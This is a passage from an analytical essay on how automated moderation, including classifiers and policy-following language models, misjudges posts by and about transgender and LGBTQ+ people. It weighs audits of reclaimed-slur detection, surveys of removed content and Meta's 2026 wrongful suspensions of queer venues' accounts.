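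The keyword counts are rougher still. The list for the children narrative includes "doctor", "surgery", "school", "books" and "Disney", and the list for women's rights includes "fair", "equal" and "swim". A flagged comment about an adult's surgery would add to the count for children. The definitions narrative also got a boost from Walsh's channel, where several of the top videos were clips from his film *What Is a Woman?*

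### Opinion or disguised hostility?

The main objection is that the categories include views people can hold without hostility. "A woman is an adult human female" is the central claim of gender-critical belief, which British employment law protects. Many people who wish transgender people no harm dislike being asked for their pronouns or worry about medical treatment for children. Channon and Mathieson define transphobia as "any negative attitudes (hate, contempt, disapproval)" towards transgender people for being transgender. A classifier that treats disapproval as sufficient can't distinguish a bigot from a voter who wants a different law.

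The researchers describe the politeness as a tactic called "mainstreaming", in which a fringe movement restates its ideas in milder language so that more people will accept them. The commenters present themselves as worried mothers or as people just asking questions, and cast transgender people as a threat to women and children. Their comments can lead readers to conclude that transgender people are dangerous without using a slur. The researchers link such claims to restrictive laws and to bomb threats against hospitals that treat transgender children.

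Channon and Mathieson also compared the comments with the videos. The hosts tended to say "predator" where commenters wrote "pervert" or worse, which the researchers take as a sign that the hosts choose their words strategically. That is plausible for professionals who depend on advertising, but it is weaker evidence about the commenters, many of whom may simply believe what they write. The theory is also hard to disprove, because even polite comments count as disguised hostility. The researchers say that almost all the comments rested on false or misleading information, but they don't report checking each one, and fact-checking can't settle who ought to compete in women's sport.

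Even if the objection is right, a transgender teenager who reads 500 comments saying she is a confused boy may be as miserable as one who reads 50 slurs, however sincere the writers are. Whether that justifies action against any single comment depends on the standard applied and the action taken. Channon and Mathieson suggest that social media companies could adapt their classifier for moderation, which would affect far more people than a filter the teenager switches on herself.

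More detailed labels would help both sides. Lameiro and colleagues added notes such as "anti-queer" or "bio-essentialist" to some of their hardest posts so users of the dataset can decide whether to count them. If Channon and Mathieson had published the number of comments in each narrative instead of keyword matches, a critic could subtract the definitions of "woman" from the 7,965 and see how much hostility was left.

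## Language models that apply written rules

The classifiers described so far learned mainly from labelled posts. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, such a classifier infers a rule from what the posts labelled harmful have in common, without ever receiving the rule that the labellers followed. If that rule changes, developers have to retrain the classifier.

In the newer method, a language model receives a written policy and a post in its prompt and returns a verdict. Suppose the policy is "Remove posts that call members of a protected group mentally ill" and the post is "Transgender people are mentally ill." A model that applies the policy correctly will flag the post. If the company adds an exception for claims about gender or sexual orientation, roughly as Meta did in January 2025, the same model should let the next such post through without retraining, so a company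 can add or withdraw a protection equally quickly.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, applies written rules and writes out its reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate, and that reasoning about every post on a platform takes too much time and computing power. In some of its own products, small, fast classifiers pick out the content that a slower reasoning model then checks.

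If the slower model sees only the posts that the fast classifier picks out, the system could miss polite hostility. If the fast classifier picks out 40% of the hostile posts about transgender people, and the slower model judges 90% of those correctly, the two together catch only 36%. OpenAI sets its fast classifiers for high recall, but Perspective's probable results on TIDEs suggest that high recall can mean flagging most of the harmless posts too.

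In OpenAI's own test, each prompt contained several policies, and an answer counted as correct only if the model was right about all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. A model's score on this test can be much lower than its accuracy on a single policy. With ten policies, for example, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score about 46% if its errors were independent.

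### Four moderation models and their rules

A guard model is a halfway case because it learns one set of rules in training but may also receive rules in the prompt. *ShieldGemma* (2024) presents a Google model that covers sexual content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. *WildGuard* (2024) presents a tool for detecting harmful requests to chatbots, harmful replies and refusals. Meta's *Llama Guard 3* explains how developers should send that model a conversation and a list of banned categories. OpenAI's moderation model for developers, omni-moderation, also has written categories, but it learned them from labelled examples rather than receiving them as text.

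| Model | Input | Output | Rule on hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-moderation | Text or image | A flag, and a score from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories | Covers hate based on gender and sexual orientation, among others, but doesn't list gender identity |
| Llama Guard 3 | Conversation and list of categories | "Safe" or "unsafe", with the categories violated | Covers hate based on protected characteristics, including gender identity |
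| ShieldGemma | Text and a written policy | Probability that the text violates the policy | Bans attacks on protected groups, mentions racial slurs and allows positive references to a group |
| WildGuard | Request to a chatbot, and its reply | Three yes-or-no answers: harmful request, harmful reply, refusal | Has a training category for hate speech, with no definition |

None of these rules settles what to do with a reclaimed slur. The published wording of a single rule can also vary. In Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the hate category covers responses that "demean or dehumanize people". Meta's prompt instructions ban hateful content and anything that "perpetuates negative stereotypes". The claim that most transgender people come to regret transition could break the second version but probably not the first.

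OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) acknowledges that its model may be biased against some groups. To reduce this bias, OpenAI filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group, to make a hateful example, or an object such as "black blanket", to make a safe one. In a test on an earlier version, adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the average area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. This measure summarises precision across all levels of recall. The pairs may teach a model that insulting an object isn't hate speech, but they can't teach it that "my sister is transgender" is harmless, because every example that names a group is an insult. Jigsaw dealt with that problem more directly by adding harmless passages about the affected groups.

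### Eight systems and 300 posts

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang tested whether systems like these can distinguish reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. They reused the 300 posts from IYKYK, which contain anti-gay, anti-Black and misogynist slurs. Labellers from the group each slur targets had judged how it was used, assuming that the writer belonged to the group too. A post counted as reclaimed if most of its labellers saw some kind of reclamation, and as derogatory if most chose "neither".

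The audit covered the four moderation models, four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama) and, for comparison, Perspective. These systems return different kinds of output, so Chance and Chang converted every result to one of the two labels.

| System | Output that counted as "derogatory" |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models and omni-moderation | The answer "derogatory" |
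| ShieldGemma | Probability of a violation above 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | "Unsafe" |
| WildGuard | "Harmful request" |
| Perspective | Identity attack score above 0.7 |

Agreement with the labellers was poor. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs and was highest for the misogynist slur. For the anti-Black slur, only Llama 3 had a positive kappa, at 0.04.

About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a program that labeled every post "reclaimed" would have an accuracy of 59%. Only GPT-4o and omni-moderation did better, and only with a longer prompt that included definitions. The same program would have an F1 of 0.74 for finding reclaimed posts, with a precision of 0.59 and perfect recall. ShieldGemma's best F1 was 0.64.

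Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the anti-gay and anti-Black slurs at high rates, almost always as hate. Chance and Chang argue that this contradicts the model's own rule, because someone who uses a slur with pride isn't demeaning anybody. Omni-moderation often gave reclaimed posts high scores, but it gave many derogatory uses of the misogynist slur hate scores near zero.

### Labels, pairs and conversions

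Some of the disagreement probably comes from the labels. The labellers agreed very little about what kind of reclamation a post contained. They may have agreed more on the simpler question of whether it contained any. But no system can agree closely with a majority vote that might have gone the other way with different labellers.

The systems also did best on the slur the labellers agreed about most and worst on the one they agreed about least. Chance and Chang suggest that the systems understand Black users' language least well. That may be true, but less consistent labels would produce the same pattern.

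The label "neither" also doesn't always mean that a post is derogatory. If labellers correctly chose "neither" for a post about cigarettes, their choice would have put it in the derogatory class, and a system that recognised the post as harmless could lose a point.

The results for omni-moderation are puzzling because Chance and Chang analyse its written explanations, but OpenAI says it returns only flags and scores. Developers can ask a GPT model for a reply and receive omni-moderation's scores alongside it. The explanations and their accompanying labels probably came from a GPT model used this way.

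If so, the audit's main conclusion is weaker than it seems. Chance and Chang paired each moderation model with what they describe as its general-purpose base, and concluded that building a system for moderation makes little difference. In the OpenAI pair, both sets of labels may come from general-purpose models. WildGuard was paired with WildLlama, but its base is Mistral 7B according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). That leaves two proper pairs, which are too few to support a general rule. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, while Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3 were practically tied.

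WildGuard's result has a different weakness, which is that its developers trained it to judge what people ask chatbots to do, and none of the test posts was a request. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as a harmful request, which gave it an F1 of zero and an accuracy of 37%. That accuracy implies that it also flagged about 90% of the derogatory posts. A bare sentence with a slur in it may resemble a request for abuse. Chance and Chang acknowledge the mismatch between the training and the test, though they also write of a system that suppresses reclaimed speech "at a rate of 100%". Running WildGuard on ordinary tweets without slurs would help show whether the slurs or the unfamiliar format caused the flags. In either case, the result is a good reason not to install WildGuard on a social media site.

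### Adding definitions to the prompt

The longer prompt defined reclaimed use as expressing pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and derogatory use as disparaging. It raised the F1 scores of GPT-4o, omni-moderation and Gemma 2 but lowered those of Llama 3 and WildLlama. The models also had to choose among eight contexts, such as quotation, sarcasm and counter-speech. With definitions, Gemma 2's accuracy on that task rose from 25% to 41%, while WildLlama's fell from 28% to 5%, worse than random guessing.

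Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. With definitions, explanations for all three slurs repeated words from the prompt, such as "identity" and "camaraderie", and lost more specific ones, such as "affectionately". But a person who had just read a definition would probably use its words too, and Chance and Chang accept that word frequencies can't show how deeply a model reasoned.

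The longer prompt defined terms and also told the models to assume that the writer belonged to the community that had reclaimed the slur. The labellers had made that assumption, but the short prompt left it out, so models given the short prompt had a different task from the labellers. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the information about the writer rather than from the definitions.

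In a cleaner test, Chance and Chang added to ShieldGemma's hate speech rule a statement that reclaimed language isn't a violation, then measured how much the model's probability of a violation changed.

| Average change | Reclaimed posts | Derogatory posts |
|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Anti-Black slur | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Misogynist slur | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Anti-gay slur (estimate) | about −0.2 | about 0 |

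They describe this as a uniform drop that didn't help the model tell the two uses apart. The drop was roughly uniform for the anti-Black slur, but overall the probability fell twice as far for reclaimed posts as for derogatory ones. The last row is an estimate from the other three and assumes that each slur had roughly similar numbers of posts in each class. If the estimate is right, the added statement worked much as intended on the only one of the three slurs that people also use against transgender people.

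A uniform drop in scores would have the same effect as raising the threshold. The researchers could test whether the new rule did better than that by comparing ShieldGemma's AUC before and after the change. They rightly note that the change is risky, since some derogatory posts also fell below the threshold or moved closer to it.

The audit treats Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard as impossible to steer with new rules, and links this to how little of their decision-making is visible. This is doubtful for Llama Guard 3, whose rules Chance and Chang themselves praise as public and documented. Meta also tells developers that they can change the model's behaviour by rewriting the category descriptions. *LPG* (2026) states that neither Llama Guard 3 nor a small version of ShieldGemma can adapt to custom policies, yet the larger ShieldGemma's scores did change when Chance and Chang amended its rule.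 Perhaps these models accept a new rule but follow it only partly, because their training still strongly influences them. Testing this for Llama Guard 3 would require running it with an amended rule.

None of the three slurs specifically targets transgender people, so the audit's error rates don't apply to slurs that do. Those slurs are less common and their reclaimed uses are more contested, so the systems could be better or worse at judging them. Not knowing who is writing makes both kinds of slur harder to judge.

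### Tests on anti-LGBTQ+ comments

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models in Detecting Anti-LGBTQIA+ User-generated Texts*, tested five language models on hostility instead of slurs. They used 4,299 comments from YouTube, Reddit and X, and classed 1,256 of them as anti-LGBTQIA+. They told each model that it was a moderator and asked it to label a comment "Normal" or "Anti-LGBTIQA+". They gave no definition, so they were testing what the models already understood by the term, not whether they could apply a rule.

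The paper's recall equals its accuracy for every model, which happens when researchers average recall over both classes and weight it by class size. That recall figure doesn't show how many hostile comments a model caught. The accuracy and false positive rates below come from the paper, and the recall and precision for hostile comments are calculated from them.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
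|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 93% | 16% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 94% | 17% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 95% | 21% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 97% | 24% | 62% |
| o1-mini | 77% | 89% | 28% | 57% |

These models rarely missed a hostile comment, but they each flagged from a sixth to more than a quarter of the harmless ones. GPT-4o caught the most hostile comments of the five models but ranked fourth in accuracy because of its false alarms. On an ordinary feed, where hostile comments are rarer, an even larger share of the flagged comments would be harmless.

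The high recall is weak evidence of an ability to detect polite hostility, because the most common word in the hostile comments was an anti-gay slur, which occurred 418 times, and most of the other common words were obscenities or insults. DeepSeek-V3 also flagged some harmless comments about transgender people. The word "trans" occurred 48 times in the comments it misjudged but at most 26 times in all the hostile comments, so at least 22 of the 48 uses were in harmless comments that it flagged.

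Older classifiers can do far worse. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a retest on machine-written text, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful samples about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". Its precision was 15%. GPT-4o's was 62%, but on a test set too different for a direct comparison.

### The same sentence, different vendors

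A platform that uses a language model also has to choose a provider. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. Mistral's moderation service gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.943, while Perspective gave them 0.514.

Those averages exaggerate the disagreement, because the vendors' scores aren't on a common scale. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that OpenAI's service flags a text at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so OpenAI's would flag a text it scored at 0.5, but Mistral's wouldn't. The scores also varied less for hate about gender and sexual orientation than for hate about education or class.

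The disagreement over slurs in friendly sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people", is harder to dismiss. When the slurs were anti-Black, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's moderation service between 0.018 and 0.142. Fasching and Lelkes call such sentences implicit hate speech, so Claude was right by their standard. Under the standard in *Policy Over Purpose*, however, a sentence like this could be a reclaimed use, and flagging it would be wrong.

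Vendors already differed in 2024, when *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services without giving them a written rule. The table gives the AUC for test sets in which half the texts concerned LGBTQIA+ people and half were a random sample.

| Texts | Amazon | Google Cloud | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comments | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
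| Short posts with explicit hate | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Machine-written texts with implicit hate | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

OpenAI's service ranked texts fairly well on implicit hate, while Microsoft's did no better than chance. But OpenAI's came only third on forum comments, so a site that chose its vendor based on one test could easily choose badly.

Most of this evidence is also out of date. Chance and Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, and Fasching and Lelkes all tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. None tested gpt-oss-safeguard or GPT-6.2 Astra, the model in OpenAI's current examples for developers. The tests of misgendering in *MisgenderMender* and of reclaimed slurs in QueerReclaimLex used the even older GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Newer models may well be much better at applying a clear rule when the prompt contains all the facts they need.

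### What a written rule can supply

The best argument for written rules is that people can read, dispute and change them. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*. A transgender organisation could likewise publish a policy on misgendering and reclaimed slurs. Any forum could adopt it without collecting thousands of labels, and a gender-critical forum could write a different policy.

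A prompt can also include context that older classifiers didn't receive, such as the message a post replies to or the pronouns in a user's profile. GPT-4 detected most of the misgendering in *MisgenderMender* when it had each person's profile, so a platform with the same information could enforce a rule against misgendering, which can't be done with a toxicity score.

A rule written in plain words can still be vague. Suppose a site bans posts that "deny transgender people's identity". One moderator would remove "Sex cannot change" under that rule and another would leave it up, and a language model has to apply one reading. The site can add a sentence to clarify the rule, which is easier than relabelling a dataset, but it then has to choose between the competing standards.

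A rule cannot supply the writer's identity, but it could allow a slur when the text shows that writers are applying it to themselves, quoting it or objecting to it. That would protect many of the clearest cases, though a harasser could get around it by starting a post with "As a trans woman". Chance and Chang recommend that human reviewers assess posts whose meaning depends on who wrote them. This could help if the reviewers can see the conversation and the account, but reviewers who see only the text lack the same information the model lacks.

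## Removed posts, suspended accounts and lost reach

The harm from a wrong flag depends on how the platform responds. It might delete a transgender woman's joke, hide it from people who don't already follow her, or count it towards suspending her account.

| Action | Effect | What the user usually learns |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nobody else can see the post | A notice, which may name a rule without explaining how the post broke it |
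| Age limit | Children and people who aren't logged in can't see the post | Usually a notice |
| Exclusion from recommendations or search | Followers may still see the post, but strangers rarely do | Sometimes an entry on a status page, often nothing |
| Limited advertising | A video stays up but earns little or nothing | On YouTube, an icon beside the video |
| Strike | The account moves closer to suspension | Usually a notice |
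| Suspension | All the account's posts disappear, and it loses contact with its followers | A notice, often with little explanation |

A hidden loss of reach is often called shadowbanning. Users have trouble confirming it, because a post may also get few views when it doesn't interest many people. EU law requires platforms to give reasons for reducing a post's visibility as well as for removing it, but a user in the United States may never find out that a post's visibility was reduced.

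Strike systems can turn a small difference in a classifier's error rates into a large difference in suspensions. Suppose a site suspends anyone who gets three strikes in a year, and two people each publish 200 harmless posts in that time. The classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of the first person's posts and 1% of the second's. If its mistakes are independent, the first person has about an 8% chance of suspension and the second about 32%, so doubling the error rate roughly quadruples the risk. Real mistakes are probably not independent, since someone who uses the same slang every day will keep triggering the same error.

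### Two surveys of people who lost posts or accounts

The most detailed evidence on who loses posts comes from *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), by Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, who surveyed US adults in autumn 2020. For the first survey, they recruited 909 people through Prolific, a panel of paid volunteers, and deliberately included many transgender people, LGBTQ people, members of racial minorities and conservatives. They asked participants whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with".

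| Group | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Black | No clear difference from white people | 16% (white people: 10%) |
| Very conservative | 34% | 14% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Liberal | 30% | 13% |
| Very liberal | 30% | 7% |
| Everyone | 29% | 12% |

The researchers then adjusted for gender, race, sexual orientation, age, education, income and politics. Transgender people had 3.2 times the odds of losing content and 4 times the odds of losing an account, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.1 to 7.6. Conservatives had 1.8 times moderates' odds of losing content and 2.9 times their odds of losing an account. Black people had 2.5 times white people's odds of losing an account.

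Nonbinary people were less likely than others to lose accounts. The model's figures imply that a nonbinary transgender person's odds of losing an account were only about 1.4 times those of a man who was not transgender, so the finding on accounts seems to apply mainly to transgender men and women.

In the second survey, people who had lost content or an account described what happened. Haimson and colleagues analysed answers from 207 of them who were transgender, Black or conservative, or more than one of these. Two researchers read each person's answers, compared them with the site's rules as far as they could, and recorded what kinds of content the site had removed.

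| Removed content | Transgender (66 people) | Black (100) | Conservative (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed as adult, but apparently within the rules | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Adult content that broke the rules | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Racial justice or racism | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Queer topics | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear misinformation | 2 | 3 | 14 |
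| Covid-19 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Slur used about oneself | 1 | 2 | 0 |

One transgender participant had posted a selfie on Tumblr with their chest taped flat, which they said the site allowed. Another had linked to an educational blog about genital surgery. A third came out as transgender on Facebook and lost the post within an hour. A fourth lost videos of cats playing with feathers because the site had classed them as sexual, a mistake that could presumably affect any user, transgender or not.

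Haimson and colleagues conclude that removed content from conservatives had usually broken the rules, while removed content from transgender and Black people had usually followed them or fallen into a grey area. The difference was clearest for adult content, where the researchers judged that the content followed the rules in 14 of 17 cases from transgender participants and 2 of 12 from conservatives.

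The researchers couldn't inspect the original posts, so these judgements rest on what participants wrote about them. One conservative participant openly described sharing a video about pornography, but someone else might have described a similar video as art. The researchers also disclose that they are all politically liberal.

Haimson and colleagues' grey area is also debatable. It includes the post "Men are trash", which a transgender participant wrote about being sexually assaulted. The researchers argue that criticism of a powerful group differs from criticism of a vulnerable one. But a rule that protects men and women equally forbids this post, so the removal may well have been correct by the platform's own standard.

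Only one of the 66 transgender participants described losing a post over a slur they had used about themselves, although classifiers often wrongly flag such uses in laboratory tests. Nudity rules led to far more removals, so a better toxicity classifier would probably have prevented only a minority overall.

### What self-reports can't establish

Haimson and colleagues had no access to the platforms' records, so they don't know whether software made any of these decisions. Participants thought that the platform itself had removed the content in 68% of cases and that a volunteer moderator had done so in about 23%. In roughly 14% they weren't sure. (Some people gave more than one answer.)

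The question's wording also leaves out people who accepted that they had broken a rule, and groups may differ in how readily they accept this.

More importantly, the analysis doesn't account for how much people post. Suppose every post has the same chance of removal, whoever writes it, and that 26% of cisgender people lose at least one post in a year. If transgender people posted twice as much, the share who lost at least one would be 1 − 0.74², or 45%, almost exactly what the survey found. There is no evidence that they post twice as much, but many transgender people depend on social media for company and medical information, so some difference is likely. They may also prefer sites with stricter nudity rules, or more people may report them out of hostility.

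Prolific's volunteers don't represent all social media users either. Including extra transgender people makes the comparison more precise, but it can't correct for differences between transgender people who join survey panels and those who don't. The timing also affected what people lost, since the autumn of 2020 coincided with the pandemic, an American election and the aftermath of George Floyd's murder.

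### YouTube and TikTok

*Trans-Centered Moderation* (Thach, Mayworm and colleagues, 2024) names YouTube, Instagram and TikTok as platforms criticized for algorithmically suppressing transgender users' content. In the best-known cases, software's share of the responsibility varied widely.

YouTube's Restricted Mode is an optional filter that schools and libraries use to hide mature videos. In March 2017, creators noticed that it hid many LGBTQ videos with nothing sexual in them. The next month, YouTube announced that it had fixed a fault in the filter, which made 12 million more videos available in the mode, including hundreds of thousands with LGBTQ content. YouTube's admission and figures are unusually good evidence of an automated error. By those figures, most of the affected videos had nothing to do with LGBTQ people. YouTube didn't say how many LGBTQ videos it had in total, so it is unclear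 whether the fault hid them at a higher rate than other videos.

Creators also complained that YouTube withheld advertising from videos with words such as "transgender" in the title. In 2019 a group of YouTubers tested thousands of title words and reported that videos with "gay" or "lesbian" in the title could lose advertising and regain it when a neutral word replaced the original. YouTube replied that it had no list of LGBTQ words that triggered this. Both accounts could be true, since a classifier can learn to treat a word as risky without anyone listing it, as early versions of Perspective did with "gay".

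In August 2019 several LGBTQ creators, including the transgender YouTuber Chase Ross, sued YouTube and its owner, Google, in Divino Group v. Google. They alleged that YouTube restricted and demonetised their videos because the creators were LGBTQ. In January 2021 a federal judge in California dismissed their federal claims, partly because the First Amendment restrains governments and YouTube is a private company. The judge didn't have to decide whether YouTube's software was biased.

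In TikTok's best-documented case, human moderators limited reach under a company policy. In December 2019 the German news site netzpolitik.org published internal rules that told moderators to limit the reach of people who seemed likely to attract bullying. The affected accounts belonged mainly to disabled people, but also to some fat and LGBTQ users. TikTok said the policy had been an early attempt to reduce bullying and was wrong. More accurate software would not have helped, because the moderators were following TikTok's instructions.

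The following year the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, found that TikTok restricted LGBTQ hashtags in several languages, including the Arabic for "transgender". TikTok attributed some restrictions to local law and others to people using the terms to look for pornography. This suggests that TikTok used a list of blocked words, a very simple form of automation. Less is known about individual removals. Haimson and colleagues cite a 2020 BBC report that TikTok had removed some transgender users' posts for breaking the rules and others for no apparent reason.

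### Two bare-chested photos on Instagram

Hindi (2024), in *Study*, recounts that in 2022 the Oversight Board asked for public comments on Instagram's removal of two posts by a couple who identify as transgender and nonbinary. The posts showed the couple shirtless with their nipples covered, and the captions discussed transgender healthcare and asked for money towards one partner's chest surgery.

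The Board's January 2023 decision describes how the posts were removed, a process outsiders seldom get to see. Meta's automated systems flagged the posts, users reported them, and human moderators reviewed them more than once. Meta then removed both under its rule on sexual solicitation. After the Board took up the case, Meta called the removals mistakes and restored the posts.

The Board overturned the original decision and criticised the nudity rules behind it. Those rules had complicated exceptions, including one for surgery, and treated female nipples differently from male ones, so a moderator had to guess a stranger's sex from a photo. No classifier can apply that distinction reliably to a nonbinary person, even with more labelled photos. The Board asked Meta to write nudity rules that don't discriminate by sex or gender.

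### Meta hands more decisions to AI

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years to enforce its rules, especially against scams and illegal content. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta would also cut back on outside contractors and that the new tools are built on large language models. MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* reports that human experts would still be in charge of designing the systems.

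By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The company aimed to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026).

Complaints about wrongful bans grew over the same months. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes Camille Hanson, who taught English from Portugal to nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, was hacked and then lost her accounts over alleged child abuse material. More than 60,000 people petitioned for an explanation of the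 bans and human review of appeals.

None of these cases had any known connection with LGBTQ people. This matters for interpreting the later cases, because a faulty system that suspends all kinds of accounts will also suspend some that belong to gay bars.

Meta replied that its new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. It also said that its older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about. Those older tools may also have been automated, so automation could still be responsible for the bans even if the new language models were not involved.

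The 13% figure is an average, so results could still have worsened for a small group. Suppose human reviewers wrongly suspend 1,000 accounts, 20 of them LGBTQ venues, and the new system wrongly suspends 870, 40 of them LGBTQ venues. Mistakes would fall by 13% overall but double for the venues.

The number of people who stay banned also depends on appeals. If humans reverse 60% of the 1,000 wrongful suspensions, 400 people stay banned. If an automated appeals system reverses only 30% of the 870, 609 stay banned, even though the first decisions were more accurate. Meta's figure doesn't measure how many mistakes remain after appeals.

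### Bars, clubs and queer organisations

In July 2026, DNA's *Your Favourite Gay Bar Is Vanishing On Instagram* reported that Meta had suspended or removed the accounts of at least five gay and queer venues in Sydney and Melbourne, with almost no explanation.

In September the same thing happened to queer clubs in California. Meta restored their pages only when politicians and journalists got involved, according to The Advocate's *Meta had to be shamed into restoring queer club pages* (2026). Wells's *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* (2026) reports that Meta also restored accounts belonging to publications and community figures.

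Jimenez Larios (2026) found in *Leather bars have a bone to pick with Meta’s moderation machine* that some San Francisco bars and queer nonprofits got their pages back within a day, some got them back after a public outcry, and some never did. The bars were preparing for the Folsom Street Fair, a leather festival expected to bring more than 200,000 people to the city. "Nobody's gonna come here if they don't know what we are," said Lex Montiel of the SF Eagle.

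In October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of Anthem Orlando, a Florida nightclub. The Advocate's *Why does Meta keep suspending the Instagram accounts of gay bars?* (2026) presents this as the latest of many such suspensions. About two weeks earlier, Meta had suspended the account of Rain on 4th, a gay bar in Austin, Texas. Its president said Meta had flagged the bar's posts, so that suspension seems to have been prompted by content rather than a hacked account.

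GLAAD then began a petition with All Out, an international LGBTQ+ campaign group, and Repro Uncensored, a free-expression group that collects reports of suspensions. The three groups ask Meta to stop deactivating LGBTQ+ accounts, restore those it wrongly penalised and make its moderation more transparent. In The Advocate's *GLAAD launches campaign urging Meta to stop censoring LGBTQ+ accounts* (2026), a GLAAD spokesperson says that Meta has known about a "harmful flaw in its moderation systems" for months and that restoring accounts is not enough.

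On 26 November, Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* reported Repro Uncensored's count of more than fifty LGBTQ+ accounts suspended in one week, apparently without breaking any rule. All Out's petition page, *Hey Meta*, claims hundreds of wrongful suspensions worldwide. Its main text refers to hundreds of LGBTQ accounts, but its summary includes reproductive health advocates in the total.

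The 2026 cases are much better evidence about queer nightlife than about speech by or about transgender people. The accounts named in this coverage belong mostly to gay bars, leather bars and mixed queer venues. The closest to a transgender account is Transfix, apparently a transgender club night in Los Angeles. The Advocate lists it among the subjects of its September story, but that doesn't establish that Meta suspended Transfix's own account. Transgender people do work at and visit many of the affected venues, and they lose a way to find one another when a venue's page disappears.

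### What Meta's employees said

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a Guardian report of 25 November on the concerns of Meta employees. The employees said the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts they should have left up. Some moderation teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size. One employee tried to contact colleagues about a problem and found that the whole team no longer existed.

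Another employee said that wrongly penalised users now had more trouble getting help, even if they knew somebody at Meta. This fits what happened to the clubs, which got their pages back after politicians and reporters intervened. A transgender teenager with 200 followers is unlikely to get that kind of help.

Meta told the Guardian that the same rules apply to everyone on its platforms and that claims of enforcement based on "political affiliation or advocacy are baseless". It repeated its accuracy figures and pointed out that people can appeal. Meta was denying deliberate bias, but the employees had described carelessness, which could hurt one group more than others without anyone at Meta intending it.

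### Does Meta suspend LGBTQ+ accounts more often than others?

Meta suspended many LGBTQ+ accounts in 2026 and restored a good number of them, and it was moving moderation work to AI at the same time. Campaigners infer that the new AI caused the suspensions and that LGBTQ+ accounts were affected more than others. Both claims are plausible, but neither has much direct evidence.

Other causes are possible. *(In)visible moderation* (Thach, Mayworm and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that people falsely report transgender users' posts to harass them, and people hostile to a leather bar could do the same to its posts. An older classifier might also have flagged photos of men in harnesses as sexual, and a human reviewer might have agreed. In most of these cases, outsiders can't tell which happened. The paper raises the same problem for research on marginalised users generally, because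 the processes behind removals are largely invisible.

The count of fifty accounts also has no comparison group. Suppose Instagram hosts 100,000 accounts for LGBTQ+ venues, groups and creators, and wrongly suspends one account in 2,000 each week regardless of subject. Fifty LGBTQ+ accounts would then be suspended every week without any bias. The count is also harder to interpret because people who have read about the campaign are more likely to report their own suspension. Assigned Media itself mentions suspensions of pro-Palestinian, reproductive health and anti-fascist accounts, and of the No Kings protest movement's account.

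Outside researchers could test the claim fairly easily, because anyone can see when a public page disappears. They could list 1,000 gay bars and 1,000 other bars in the same cities, check their Instagram pages every day for six months, and compare how many vanish and for how long. They would need to match the bars on how much skin their photos show. If the gay bars still disappeared twice as often, general carelessness would no longer be a good explanation. The same method would work for comparing transgender support groups with other support groups, such as those for people with diabetes.

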